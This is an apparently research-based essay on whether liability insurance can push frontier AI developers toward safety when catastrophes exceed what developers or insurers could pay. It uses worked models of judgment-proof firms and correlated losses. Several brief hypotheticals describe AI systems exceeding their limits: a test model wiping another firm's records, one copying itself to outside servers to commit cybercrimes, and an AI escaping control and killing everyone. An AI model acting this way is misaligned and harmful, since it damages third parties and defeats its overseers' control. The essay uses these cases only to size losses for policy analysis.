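# Insurance and AI catastrophes too large for any insurer to pay for

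## How liability insurance works and where its limits lie

Liability insurance is a contract in which an insurer agrees to pay the damages that a person or firm owes to others for harming them. Drivers, doctors, factories and shipping lines all buy it. It spreads losses and can also make the insured firm more careful. An insurer that will have to pay for an accident has a reason to estimate how likely it is, charge more when the risk is higher, and turn away firms that look reckless. Some scholars and insurance start-ups want insurers to put the same pressure on frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models.

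Some of the accidents people fear from frontier AI would cost more than the developer owns. Some would cost more than its insurer owns as well, and the worst would leave nobody alive to file a claim. Insurance influences a firm's conduct through money, so its effect depends heavily on who has money to lose.

### From accident to payout

In a hypothetical case, a developer is testing a model when it gets into a logistics company's computers and wipes the company's shipping records. The company, which has never done business with the developer, sues. The developer faces a claim of third-party liability, which is legal responsibility for harm to anyone outside the firm, whether or not they are customers.

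Whether the developer owes anything depends on the rule the court applies. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell 2008) describes the two basic rules. Under negligence, the usual rule, an injurer pays only if it took less care than the court thinks it should have. Under strict liability, which courts apply mainly to especially dangerous activities such as using explosives, an injurer pays for any accident it causes, however careful it was. Suppose the logistics company wins and the court awards it $100 million.

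The developer has been paying its insurer a yearly premium, the price of the policy. The policy has a retention of $10 million, meaning that the developer bears the first $10 million of any loss before anyone else pays (householders know this as a deductible). It also has a policy limit of $60 million, the most the insurer will pay. The insurer in turn has reinsurance, which is insurance that insurers buy to pass on part of their own losses. In the form that NAIC's *Glossary of Insurance Terms*, a reference list from the association of American state insurance regulators, calls "excess of loss", the insurer pays claims up to a stated amount and the reinsurer pays the rest. If that amount is $20 million, the award divides into these layers, a layer being a band of loss that falls to one payer:

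| Part of the $100 million award | Who bears it |
|---|---|
| First $10 million | The developer (its retention) |
| Next $20 million | The insurer |
| Next $40 million | The reinsurer |
| Last $30 million | The developer again, if it has the money |

All of this assumes that the policy covers the accident. An exclusion is a clause that removes some kind of loss from coverage. If the policy had an exclusion for AI, the developer would owe the whole $100 million. AI exclusions are becoming more common in the policies of ordinary businesses that use AI. According to *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), by the Washington think tank CSIS, state regulators have approved more than 80 percent of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies.

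An insurer can promise $60 million in return for a far smaller premium because it sells many policies. If a thousand firms each have a 1 percent chance of an accident in a given year, and the accidents are unrelated, the insurer can expect about ten claims and budget for them. It can't budget this way for correlated losses, in which a single cause harms many policyholders at once. If all thousand firms use the same AI model, the insurer may receive no claims for years and then a thousand in a week when the model fails. CSIS considers this a real possibility because so many businesses depend on so few models.

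A company can insure itself through a captive, which is an insurer it owns, or join a mutual, which is an insurer owned jointly by its policyholders. A captive's money is still its parent's money, and the arrangement brings in nobody new to check the parent's work on safety. In a mutual, rival developers would pay for one another's accidents, so they would want to know how likely those accidents were.

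### Moral hazard and the insurer's tools

Moral hazard is the fall in care that follows when someone else will bear the loss, and it can arise without anybody behaving badly. Suppose the invented developer's accident has a 2 percent chance of happening each year, and tighter containment of models under test would halve that chance at a cost of $500,000 a year. The spending is worthwhile for society because it cuts the expected harm from $2 million a year to $1 million. An uninsured developer that could pay the full award would make the same calculation and buy the containment.

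With the policy, the developer bears only $40 million of the $100 million. If the insurer cannot tell whether the developer has tightened containment, the premium stays the same either way. Halving the risk then saves the developer $400,000 a year in expected payments but costs it $500,000, so it skips the containment.

If the insurer can see the containment and price it, a fair premium falls by $600,000 a year, because the expected payout under the policy falls from $1.2 million to $600,000. Added to the $400,000 the developer already saves, this makes a total saving of $1 million, which equals the drop in expected harm. In Shavell's general version, *x* is spending on care, *p(x)* is the probability of an accident and *h* is the harm. Society does best when *x* + *p(x)h* is as small as possible. A fully insured firm whose premium equals *p(x)h* minimises the same sum, so it chooses the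 right amount of care. Where insurers cannot observe care, the model predicts that firms will buy only partial cover and will tend to take too little care.

This depends on the insurer being able to see what the developer does and on the developer having the last $30 million. A developer without that money is judgment-proof, meaning it cannot pay the damages a court could award and so is not fully deterred by them.

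Concern about moral hazard led many countries to delay the sale of liability insurance for decades. The Soviet Union did not allow it at all, and American law still sometimes forbids cover for punitive damages. Shavell nonetheless finds that in basic models, selling liability insurance makes society better off, because the firms that buy it gain and their victims are still fully compensated. Shavell adds that this argument needs changing when the injurer cannot pay in full.

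Insurers can restore some of the care that policyholders stop taking once they are covered. Ben-Shahar and Logue (2012), in *Outsourcing Regulation*, argue that insurance can even reduce carelessness overall, because it turns a vague threat of lawsuits into specific instructions with prices attached. They list eleven techniques, and Baker and Swedloff (2013), in *Regulation by Liability Insurance*, sort much the same material into seven categories. Five tools matter most for AI.

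The first is the risk-priced premium, which the insurer sets according to how dangerous the firm is, so that safer firms pay less. Cost-sharing, through a retention or a percentage of each claim, leaves some of the loss with the firm. Cost-sharing is a weak tool on its own. In the invented case, the containment would pay for itself only if the developer had to bear more than half of the award.

Inspecting a risk gives an insurer the information it needs to price it. For example, CSIS reports that the reinsurer Munich Re covers the performance of an AI mortgage-screening tool that it has evaluated itself. Insurers can also attach conditions to cover. Beazley, a specialist insurer, requires clients to answer structured questions about how they govern their AI. If a firm breaks the terms of its policy, the insurer may refuse to pay the claim.

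Refusing to insure a firm is the bluntest way for an insurer to influence it. It works only if the firm needs insurance to operate, because a lender, a customer or the law requires it.

Fire insurers used several of these tools together in Chicago in the 1890s, when the city was building the World's Columbian Exposition, a fairground with facades of plaster and jute and miles of untried electrical wiring. According to UL's *Engineering Progress* (2019), the insurers considered denying cover, and the threat led the fair's director, Daniel Burnham, to strengthen the fire brigade and water supply and to inspect more strictly than he had planned. The insurers' associations brought in William Merrill, a young electrical engineer from Boston, to inspect the wiring and exhibits. The insurers then issued the policies, partly because of his inspections.

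Merrill then persuaded insurers and some equipment makers to back a permanent testing laboratory, which became Underwriters Laboratories. It opened in 1894 above a fire patrol station, with $350 of equipment, according to UL Research Institutes' *Our History*. In its early decades, about half of the products submitted passed its tests. The laboratory separated its finances from the insurers' in 1917 and relied on fees that manufacturers owed whether their products passed or failed.

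This friendly account comes from the organisation itself, but it includes some awkward facts. A fire at the fair in the summer of 1893 killed twelve firemen, and investigators blamed the design of a smokestack. The early work of UL and other fire-prevention experts also helped to make asbestos popular in houses and schools, long before anyone had proved how deadly it was to inhale. Fire insurers did not pay for lung disease, so they had no financial reason to look for it.

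### Which harms liability covers

A liability insurer likewise watches for whatever the courts might make its policyholder pay for. In practice that means accidents, usually caused by negligence, where a victim can identify a loss and the firm that caused it.

Victims of many harms that people attribute to AI would struggle to win compensation in court. A worker whose trade disappears because software does it more cheaply has lost a great deal but usually has nobody to sue. If false claims written by a dozen different models reduce trust in elections, no plaintiff can show which developer caused which loss. Courts have good reason to require proof of causation. In Shavell's example, a polluting firm is liable only for the cancers it caused, because making it pay for every cancer in the district could shut down worthwhile production. But the rule also leaves harm with no traceable cause uncompensated.

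Economists have a partial remedy when the only problem is that injurers are hard to identify. If one in four faces a judgment, courts can award four times the harm, so that an injurer's expected payment equals the harm caused. This is little help in a catastrophe, because it multiplies damages that were already too large to pay. Suing is also expensive. Shavell cites estimates that the liability system spends a dollar or more on administration for every dollar a victim receives, so small losses spread over millions of people may never come to court.

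Deliberate harm is another gap in liability insurance. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, points out that attackers cannot insure their attacks, and concludes that insurers can hope to reduce only accidents. If a developer's carelessness let an attacker misuse its model, a court might find the developer negligent, but the victim would have a harder case to prove against the developer than against the attacker.

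*Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983) lists four factors that determine how much a society should rely on liability and how much on direct safety rules: whether private parties or the authorities know more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, whether it would face a suit at all, and what each system costs to run. For frontier AI, the first two factors conflict. Developers probably know more about their models than any government does, which favours liability, but the largest accidents would cause far more harm than developers could pay for, which favours safety rules.

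### Three bands of loss

It helps to sort possible AI losses by who could pay for them.

The first band covers losses that the developer can pay itself. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, agreed to pay book authors $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case, and CSIS notes that the money comes from the company's own balance sheet. The company can pay it, and the prospect of another such bill gives it a reason to take care.

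The second band covers losses too big for the developer but within the reach of insurers, the industry acting together, or the state. Trout gives the example of a model, still in testing, that copies itself to outside servers and commits several major cybercrimes before anyone shuts it down. *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) puts the worldwide cost of the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack at roughly $10 billion, and that of the 2024 CrowdStrike outage, in which a security company's faulty update crashed its customers' computers around the world, at tens of billions. (Trout works for a start-up that sells AI insurance, though the research predates the job.) Where this band begins depends on the firm, since Google could absorb a $10 billion loss that might bankrupt a younger company dependent on investors' money.

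The third band is for losses that nobody could pay. A pandemic that terrorists engineered with a model's help would belong here if it were as bad as COVID-19, which cost the United States alone roughly $16 trillion by the estimate Trout uses. It is unclear where the band begins, because a rich state can borrow enough to compensate some victims of almost any disaster. Human extinction clearly falls within it. If an AI system escaped its developer's control and killed everyone, nobody would be left to file a claim, rule on it or pay it, so an insurer could sell a policy against that outcome without risking any money.

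An insurer polices a risk because it expects to pay for the losses. What can that self-interest do about losses in the second band, where the insurer would pay only part, or in the third, where it would pay a negligible share or, in the case of extinction, nothing?

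## Why a developer that cannot pay for a catastrophe takes too little care

A company can lose no more than it owns. A developer with $20 billion goes bankrupt whether a court makes it pay for $20 billion of harm or $1 trillion, but in the second case the victims go without the other $980 billion. The owners lose the same amount either way, so the threat of a lawsuit gives them no reason to work harder at preventing the larger accident.

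Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, gives the example of an electric utility with $100 million in assets that is considering building a nuclear plant. An accident could cost billions, but the utility considers only the $100 million it can lose. It may build a plant it should not build, and then spend too little on running it safely. Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, applies the argument to AI and points out that this is moral hazard. The public bears the loss in place of an insurer but receives no premium.

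### The model

As before, *x* is spending on care and *p(x)* is the chance of an accident. Each further dollar of care buys less safety than the one before. An accident does a fixed amount of harm, now written *L*. The firm is strictly liable for that harm but can pay no more than its assets, *A*. For now it has no insurance, and it cares only about its average result.

Society's total cost, *x* + *p(x)L*, is smallest where

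1 + *p′(x)L* = 0, or equivalently −*p′(x)L* = 1.

The term *p′(x)* is the rate at which the chance of an accident changes as care increases, and it is negative. In words, the firm should keep spending on care until the last dollar prevents one dollar of expected harm.

The firm itself minimises *x* + *p(x)*min(*L*, *A*), where min(*L*, *A*) is whichever of the two is smaller. If it can pay for all the harm, its problem is the same as society's. If it can't, it stops where

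1 + *p′(x)A* = 0, or equivalently −*p′(x)A* = 1.

A developer stops spending on care when the last dollar reduces its own expected losses by one dollar. That dollar reduces the total expected harm by *L/A* dollars, where *L* is the damage and *A* is the most the developer could pay. If the developer could pay only a fiftieth of the damage, it stops when one more dollar of care would still prevent about $50 of expected harm.

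### A trillion-dollar accident

These numbers are illustrative, because nobody knows how the chance of an AI catastrophe depends on safety spending. Suppose a developer that spends nothing on safety has a 1 percent chance each year of causing $1 trillion of harm, and every $69 million of yearly safety spending halves that chance. The yearly chance is then *p(x)* = 0.01*e*^(−*x*/100), where *x* is yearly safety spending in millions of dollars.

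Putting this into society's condition gives 0.0001*e*^(−*x*/100) × 1,000,000 = 1, so the best level of care is 100 × ln(100), or about $461 million a year. For a firm that can't pay in full, *A* replaces 1,000,000, and the firm's best level of care is 100 × ln(*A*/10,000), with *A* also in millions.

| What the firm has to lose | Care per year | Yearly chance of the accident | Compared with the best level |
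|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion or less | Nothing | 1 in 100 | 100 times |
| $20 billion | $69 million | 1 in 200 | 50 times |
| $130 billion | $257 million | 1 in 1,300 | 7.7 times |
| $250 billion | $322 million | 1 in 2,500 | 4 times |
| $1 trillion or more | $461 million | 1 in 10,000 | The same |

With this formula, doubling the firm's assets halves the risk it runs, as long as its assets are between $10 billion and $1 trillion. The firm with $20 billion could prevent about $4.9 billion of expected harm a year by spending another $391 million. It doesn't, because nearly all the benefit would go to other people.

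At the bottom of the scale, a firm with $10 billion spends nothing on care because the first $1 million would cut its yearly chance of ruin by about one in ten thousand, which is worth only $1 million to it. Shavell proves more generally that a firm with few enough assets takes no care at all. The $10 billion figure depends entirely on the invented formula. A real company of that size would also face many smaller accidents that it could pay for, and some of the precautions against those would help prevent the large one.

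The model can also help judge whether a firm should be in the business at all. The firm with $20 billion spends $69 million a year on care and has an expected liability of another $100 million a year. It will therefore go ahead with any project that brings in more than $169 million a year, even though the expected harm at that level of care is $5 billion a year.

### Negligence, and care paid for out of the same money

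Shavell finds that the judgment-proof problem is milder under negligence than under strict liability, although strict liability is nominally the harsher rule. A firm that spends enough on care to meet the court's standard escapes liability completely under negligence, whereas under strict liability that spending only makes a payout less likely. If the court in the example requires $461 million of care, any firm with more than about $368 billion in assets would save money by complying. A firm with exactly that much would spend only $361 million on care under strict liability. The firm with $130 billion would still choose to be negligent, because its care and expected losses would together cost $357 million, less than the $461 million needed to comply.

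This helps only if the court knows how much care is enough, which is hard to know for frontier AI. If the court sets the standard at $200 million, the $130 billion firm will spend only that much, which is less than it would have spent under strict liability.

In 1990 the economist T. Randolph Beard found that limited assets can also encourage care. Shavell's model assumes that spending on care does not reduce the assets victims could claim, but it usually does. A firm that expects to go bankrupt is therefore partly spending money that would have gone to its victims. If there is a 50% chance of an accident that bankrupts the firm, a dollar of care costs the owners only 50 cents, because half the time they would have lost that dollar anyway. This acts as a subsidy for care, and in theory a poor firm could even take too much.

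However, the subsidy is only as large as the chance of the accident. If that chance is 1 in 200, a dollar of care costs the owners 99.5 cents. In the worked example, the subsidy raises the $20 billion firm's spending by roughly $150,000 a year, against a shortfall of $391 million. Trout, drawing on later work by Shavell, concludes that the effect would do little for catastrophic risks. The subsidy also applies only to precautions that make an accident less likely, not to those that make it less severe.

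### What an insurance policy adds

Suppose the firm has a policy with limit *Q*, and the insurer sees every precaution and charges a fair premium of *p(x)Q*. If the trillion-dollar accident happens, the insurer pays *Q* and the firm still loses everything. The firm's yearly cost is *x* + *p(x)A* + *p(x)Q*, so it behaves as though it had *A* + *Q* to lose. The firm takes more care because the premium charges it every year for harm it could not pay for after an accident.

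How much this helps depends on the size of the policy relative to the firm. A $2 billion policy raises annual spending on care from zero to $18 million at a firm with $10 billion, and cuts its risk by a sixth. It adds about $9.5 million at the firm with $20 billion, and about $1.5 million at the firm with $130 billion, which is less than 1% of that firm's $257 million budget. It does nothing at a firm with $1 billion, because $3 billion of exposure is still too little in this example to justify spending anything on care.

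Trout thinks the largest policy insurers could sell to one company is roughly $20 billion. A policy of that size would lead a firm with $20 billion to double its spending on care, which would halve its risk. The firm with $130 billion would spend $14 million more on care and reduce its risk by 13 percent.

All of these gains disappear if the insurer can't observe how much care the firm takes, because the firm then weighs only its own assets again. In the trillion-dollar case, the policy doesn't weaken the firm's incentive to take care, since the accident would still ruin it. But if an accident is small enough for the policy to cover, the firm has less reason to prevent it, which is ordinary moral hazard.

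The firms whose safety would improve most with insurance also have the least reason to buy it. Shavell imagines somebody with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of harm. Full cover would protect them from a loss of $30,000, but 70% of the premium would pay for harm that the victims would otherwise have borne. Shavell shows that a firm in this position buys no cover if it cares only about its average result, and that a firm that dislikes risk buys none if its assets fall below some critical level. Developers may still want insurance against accidents they could survive. For larger accidents, this result is the main economic argument for making insurance compulsory.

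### How much developers can pay

In 2025, Trout tested the idea on real companies by asking which could survive an unexpected liability of $20 billion. Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon easily could, since each had net assets and revenues in the hundreds of billions. Most of the start-ups could not. Their assets were largely algorithms, brands and staff, which lose much of their value in a bankruptcy. California does not enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor, so a failing laboratory's researchers could leave at once.

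Trout was less sure about Anthropic and OpenAI, which would not have had the cash but might have raised it. Anthropic was then worth about $60 billion and had revenue of around $2 billion a year. OpenAI was worth $300 billion and was losing billions a year. If either had faced a disaster, its investors might have put in more money or rushed to pull out.

Anthropic's finances have changed greatly since then. By Mowshowitz's (2026) reading of the prospectus in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the company had raised $141 billion over its life and still had $131 billion when it filed in October 2026, before selling shares to the public. *Anthropic IPO*, a guide to the November amendment of the filing by the personal-finance site SmartAsset, puts cash and short-term investments at $131.85 billion on September 30. The share sale then raised about $91.6 billion, and a separate sale to seven technology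 companies raised about $26 billion, as Anthropic (2026) announced on November 20. The total is almost $250 billion, before fees and any spending since September.

Trout's $20 billion liability would use up about a twelfth of this. OpenAI has also become much richer, raising $122 billion in March 2026, though projections that Trout cites implied it would lose up to $14 billion that year. Elon Musk's xAI now belongs to the rocket company SpaceX, which raised $85.7 billion in its June listing, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, with valuation near $1.5 trillion* (2026). A $20 billion judgment could still bankrupt a smaller developer such as the French company Mistral, which was worth about $6 billion when Trout wrote.

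Trout concluded that inability to pay was not the industry's main problem, despite having expected it to be. The new figures strengthen that conclusion for accidents costing tens of billions of dollars. Friedman argued in October 2025 that no AI firm could fully cover a disaster on the scale of Hurricane Katrina, which did an estimated $125 billion of damage. Anthropic now holds about twice that in cash. A developer with that much cash has a reason to prevent a Katrina-sized accident even without an insurer.

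For a $1 trillion catastrophe, the argument still holds but is weaker than it was. In the worked example, a firm with $250 billion takes 4 times the best level of risk, compared with 7.7 times for a firm with $130 billion. For a disaster as costly as COVID-19, at $16 trillion, the same formula gives 64 times for the firm with $250 billion. More cash also makes ordinary insurance less useful as a remedy, because a policy of a few billion dollars adds little to what the richest developers already have at stake.

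These estimates are probably too generous in one respect. According to SmartAsset, Anthropic also has about $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, mostly for computing. If the company failed, its suppliers and landlords would make claims alongside the victims. They would not claim the full amount, because they could resell much of the capacity, but a few hundred billion dollars of cash might still fall well short of the total claims.

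### What the owners stand to lose

A developer's cash determines how much victims could collect, but it may be the wrong measure of its owners' fear of an accident. That fear depends on what the owners would lose, including all the profits they expect in future. The share sale valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion (Krudy 2026, *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut*). If shareholders believe that valuation, a $1 trillion accident could cost them as much as the harm it causes. In the model, they would then want the full $461 million of care.

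This is the best reason to think the judgment-proof model exaggerates the danger from rich developers. Trout takes the point from the economists Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric, who studied firms that want to survive as well as to protect their current assets. They found that if the main threat to such a firm's survival is a liability claim, it may take even more care than is best for society. If the main threat is ordinary business failure, it takes less care than the judgment-proof model predicts, because spending on safety makes failure more likely.

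Frontier developers look closer to the second case. They have promised enormous sums for computing and expect to be overtaken if they slow down. As Mowshowitz reads its prospectus, Anthropic treats using AI to improve AI as the core of its business plan, warns that it will lose to its rivals if it does not succeed, and would slow its work only as part of an industry-wide effort. Trout guesses that the heads of OpenAI and xAI would not act much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash against a major accident. This is only an intuition, but Anthropic's prospectus fits it fairly well.

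### Limited liability and the move to small firms

Limited liability also caps investors' losses. Shareholders can lose what they paid for their shares, but victims normally cannot pursue them for more. Google's parent Alphabet owns roughly 14 percent of Anthropic, according to SmartAsset. If Anthropic caused a catastrophe, Alphabet could lose that stake, but its other assets would be safe unless a court found Alphabet itself at fault. Trout counts Musk's personal fortune, then about $374 billion, as a reason to think xAI could pay a large judgment. Musk could choose to rescue the company, but the law would not ordinarily require him to.

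Courts can sometimes "pierce the corporate veil" and hold a company's owners liable for its debts. Shavell lists this among the possible remedies, because owners with assets at risk would have a reason to control what the company does. Where courts rarely do this, a large company can leave its most dangerous work to a small firm with little to lose.

Al Ringleb and Steven Wiggins looked for signs of this in American industry in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-Term Hazards* (1990). They studied hazards such as cancer-causing chemicals, where victims may fall ill decades after exposure and a small firm can pay out its profits and close long before anyone sues. They found that between 1967 and 1980, the number of small firms grew faster in industries where workers were more exposed to dangerous substances. They estimated that the wish to avoid liability had increased the number of small corporations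 in the United States by roughly 20 percent.

Trout cites this work, along with later research on oil drillers, as strong evidence that the judgment-proof effect is real. But the work is less conclusive about the cause than a controlled experiment would be, because dangerous industries differ from safe ones in other ways. Small firms may have multiplied in dangerous industries partly because safety inspectors watched small firms less closely. The comparison with AI is also loose. An AI catastrophe could be sudden, leaving no time to wind up the company first, and a tiny firm can't afford to train a frontier model.

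It could, however, test or adapt one. A rich developer might hand risky experiments to a thinly funded subsidiary, or leave the riskiest uses of its models to start-ups that buy access to them. A policy of a few billion dollars would make the most difference to these companies, provided the insurer could see what they were doing. Insurers would have to cover one of the largest developers for hundreds of billions of dollars to change its reasoning about a trillion-dollar accident. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that even the whole insurance industry might not have enough capacity for a catastrophic AI incident, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026).

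## How large an AI loss private insurers can carry

No insurer sells an AI developer hundreds of billions of dollars of cover. Specialist AI insurers offer at most $25 million to $50 million per policyholder, according to CSIS. CSIS also cites an October 2025 *Financial Times* report that the broker Aon had arranged up to $300 million of cover for OpenAI's emerging AI risks. Companies in older industries can buy much larger policies. A big airline can get a few billion dollars of liability cover, and the owner of a nuclear plant can get about as much, most of it for damage to the plant itself.

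| Amount | What it is | Source and date |
|---|---|---|
| $25–50 million | Most that a specialist AI policy pays | CSIS, 2026 |
| About $300 million | OpenAI's reported cover for AI risks | *Financial Times*, October 2025 |
| A few billion dollars | Largest policies for airlines and nuclear plants | Typical of the early 2020s |
| About $20 billion | Most that one company could buy from all insurers together | Trout, 2025 |
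| About $1.1 trillion | Surplus of all US property and casualty insurers | End of 2024 |
| About $16 trillion | Cost of COVID-19 to the United States | Estimate used by Trout, 2025 |

Surplus is what insurers own beyond what they expect to owe. A $1 trillion AI accident would use up about nine-tenths of the American insurance industry's surplus. That surplus also has to cover unexpected losses on the country's insured houses, cars, factories and hospitals, so no insurer could responsibly risk more than a small part of its own surplus on AI.

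In its prospectus of October 26, 2026, Anthropic warns that insurers may lack the expertise and capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident (EconoTimes, *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity*, 2026). It also says that its current policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" (quoted in Zeballos-Roig, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*, 2026). Companies list many risks in their prospectuses because shareholders can sue over a risk they leave out, so these warnings prove little on their own. But Anthropic's insurance has already failed to cover the full cost of a much smaller loss, its $1.5 billion copyright settlement (Sellers, *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, 2026), which was 0.15% of $1 trillion.

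Insurers are trying to drop AI risks they already cover. CSIS counted more than 60 property and casualty insurers that filed for AI exclusions in 2026. W.R. Berkley proposed to refuse any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a plaintiff's accusation might be enough to void the cover. Some filings are only precautions. AIG, for instance, says it has no current plans to use its exclusion.

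Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) are more hopeful in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*. They include staff of insurers, brokers, universities and AI companies, though most of them do not vouch for every claim in the report. They think insurers could offer AI policies with limits in the billions by 2030 if they pool their incident data and agree on standards. But for now they advise insurers to exclude losses that start with a failure at the company supplying the model. For the worst cases, such as biological weapons or loss of control over an AI system, they expect the world will need new institutions, possibly including government backstops, which would pay losses above what private parties carry.

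### Why correlation matters more than size

Insurers can absorb very large losses as long as the losses are unrelated. A reinsurer may cover part of the risk on an oil platform, a satellite and a chemical plant, and a disaster at one does not make a disaster at the others more likely. Losses on AI policies may not be independent in this way.

Suppose an insurer covers *n* firms. Each firm's yearly loss has variance *σ*², a measure of how widely the loss scatters around its average. The correlation between any two firms' losses is *r*, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always move together. Adding up the losses gives a total variance of *nσ*² from the firms taken singly and *n*(*n* − 1)*rσ*² from the pairs. The average loss per firm is the total divided by *n*, so its variance is the total variance divided by *n*²:

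Var(average) = *σ*²/*n* + (1 − 1/*n*)*rσ*² = *rσ*² + (1 − *r*)*σ*²/*n*.

The last term shrinks toward zero as the insurer signs up more firms, but the term *rσ*² does not depend on *n*, so growth cannot bring the variance below it. If *r* is 0.1, a pool of a million firms is no steadier than a pool of ten unrelated ones.

Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 firms that all use the same AI model. Each firm has a 1 percent chance a year of losing $10 million, an amount any sizeable insurer could easily pay. Expected claims total $1 billion a year. If the losses are unrelated, the insurer can expect about 100 claims a year and almost never more than 140, so $1.4 billion would cover the claims in nearly any year.

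Now suppose that a tenth of each firm's risk comes from the model itself. About once in a thousand years, the model fails and causes a loss at every firm at once. Each firm still has a 1 percent chance of a loss, and expected claims are still $1 billion, but the correlation between any two firms is about 0.1. In an ordinary year, the insurer receives about 90 claims and does slightly better than before. In a year when the model fails, it receives 10,000 claims and owes $100 billion.

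Insuring another 10,000 customers that use the same model would raise the bill for the bad year to $200 billion. Growth would also do little to steady the average loss per firm. If losses were unrelated, going from 10,000 firms to a million would cut the standard deviation of that average from about $10,000 to about $1,000. With the shared model, the same growth would cut it by less than $200, from about $313,000.

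The once-in-a-thousand-years figure is invented, and nobody has the data to replace it with a real one. But one fault could cause losses at many firms, because three companies supply the models behind more than 80 percent of deployments, according to Trout and colleagues. Kevin Kalinich of Aon, whom CSIS quotes, has said that insurers can't afford a mistake by one AI provider that "ends up as 1,000 or 10,000 losses". However, firms use different versions of a model, with different safeguards and for different work, so a defect that garbles medical records might not affect a warehouse.

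Reinsurers normally spread their money over several kinds of insurance. The Geneva Association (2025), an international think tank for the insurance industry, doubts that this would work well for generative AI, because one failure could lead to claims in many kinds of insurance at once. Trout and colleagues warn that a catastrophe with about $100 billion of direct damage could reduce economic output by several trillion dollars if it set off a slowdown and insurers suddenly withdrew cover.

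An insurer that covered only the developers would face a different problem because there are so few of them. With five policyholders, the variance of the average loss is still a fifth of *σ*², the variance of a single policyholder's loss, even if their accidents are unrelated. The accidents may well be related, since the developers train their models in similar ways and the same attackers probe all of them.

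### Which tests of insurability AI fails

Insurers consider more than the size and correlation of losses before taking on a new kind of risk. In 1982 Baruch Berliner, an actuary at the reinsurer Swiss Re, set out nine criteria for judging whether private insurers can cover a risk, and the industry still uses them. The Geneva Association applied these criteria to generative AI in October 2025, looking mainly at ordinary businesses that use it.

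| Criterion | The problem with generative AI |
|---|---|
| Randomness of losses | Without systematic testing, insurers can't tell whether failures happen at random |
| Maximum possible loss | Wrong or malicious code could disrupt services on a huge scale |
| Average loss | Incidents can be expensive, and there is little history from which to estimate their cost |
| Loss frequency | Data are scarce, though there should be enough claims in the medium term |
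| Information asymmetry | Insurers struggle to check how clients manage their AI |
| Adequate premiums | Uncertainty pushes up prices, perhaps beyond what small firms can afford |
| Acceptable coverage limits | Insurers hesitate to offer high limits |
| Consistency with public policy | Harmful or biased output may make some cover unacceptable |
| Legal permissibility | The law on copyright, liability and AI is still changing |

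The association graded each criterion green, yellow or red, where red means the risk violates the criterion under traditional insurance. CSIS reports the grades inconsistently. In its opening list of judgments, AI fails on maximum possible loss, loss frequency and information asymmetry, and the other six criteria are at risk. In its main text, AI fails on average loss instead of loss frequency, and five of the remaining criteria are yellow and one is green.

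The main text is almost certainly right that there are three failures and that average loss is the third. A short summary from the Geneva Association (2025) lists maximum possible loss, average loss and information asymmetry as the worst problems, and the association shows little concern about frequency in the full report. The exact count matters little, because the association calls its grading inherently subjective and accepts that people may disagree about the boundary between yellow and red ratings.

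CSIS considers information asymmetry the most fundamental of the failures, since the others would be easier to fix if insurers could see what their clients were doing. That is plausible for everyday business risks. Better information would help an insurer set premiums, estimate how often claims will occur and identify careless customers. It might also show that a particular catastrophe was less likely than the insurer had feared, but it would not increase the money available if the catastrophe happened anyway.

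Insurers have long used policy limits to cap their maximum possible loss. An insurer can sell a policy with a $2 billion limit to a company that could cause $1 trillion of harm, but the policy would not cover the other $998 billion.

### Why the insurer is judgment-proof too

A policy limit caps an insurer's losses just as bankruptcy caps a developer's, so past a certain point a worse accident costs the insurer nothing more. Suppose a developer could cause accidents of three sizes and has a policy with a $2 billion limit and, for simplicity, no retention. The figures are illustrative.

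| Size of loss | Yearly chance | Expected harm per year | Insurer's expected payment per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 2% | $20 million | $20 million |
| $20 billion | 0.2% | $40 million | $4 million |
| $1 trillion | 0.01% | $100 million | $0.2 million |
| Total | | $160 million | $24.2 million |

The $1 trillion accident is a tail loss, meaning a very unlikely loss too large for any private party to pay. It makes up 62.5 percent of the expected harm but only 0.8 percent of the insurer's expected payout. Halving its probability would save society $50 million a year and the insurer $100,000.

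Suppose a yearly programme of tests could achieve that halving for $5 million. Society would gain ten times the cost, but an insurer that paid for the tests would lose $4.9 million a year. The insurer would also have no reason to offer the developer a discount large enough to cover the tests, because a fair premium would fall by only $100,000. This would be true even for the most careful insurer with a perfect view of the developer's work.

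A higher policy limit gives the insurer more financial reason to reduce the tail risk, but the effect grows slowly. At $20 billion, the highest limit Trout thinks one company could buy, the insurer's expected payment rises to $62 million a year and the tail's share of it to about 3 percent. Halving the tail risk would then save the insurer $1 million. The $5 million programme would not pay for itself until the limit reached $100 billion.

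Abolishing the limit would not solve the problem either, because the insurer, like the developer, would be judgment-proof in a large enough accident. An insurer with $30 billion of capital that promised to cover every loss could pay only $30 billion toward a $1 trillion accident, and victims would not be compensated for the rest.

An insurer that ignores very rare, very large losses is unlikely to learn its mistake from experience. An accident with a 0.01 percent chance of happening each year has a 99.5 percent chance of not happening in the next 50 years. Until it happened, an insurer that spent nothing on studying the risk would look slightly more profitable than a rival that studied it.

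An insurer trying to reduce smaller claims can still make catastrophes less likely, because accidents of different sizes can have the same causes. Suppose better containment of models under test halved the chance of all three losses. The insurer would save $12.1 million a year, so it would be willing to spend $5 million on the containment, and society would gain $80 million.

The precautions an insurer requires against smaller losses would reduce the risk of a catastrophe only to the extent that the two share causes, which is hard to know before a catastrophe happens. Good security against theft and careful logging of what AI agents do would probably help with accidents of every size. Testing whether a model could help somebody make a pandemic virus probably does little to prevent outages or lost data, so the insurer has almost no financial reason to ask for it.

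### Catastrophe bonds

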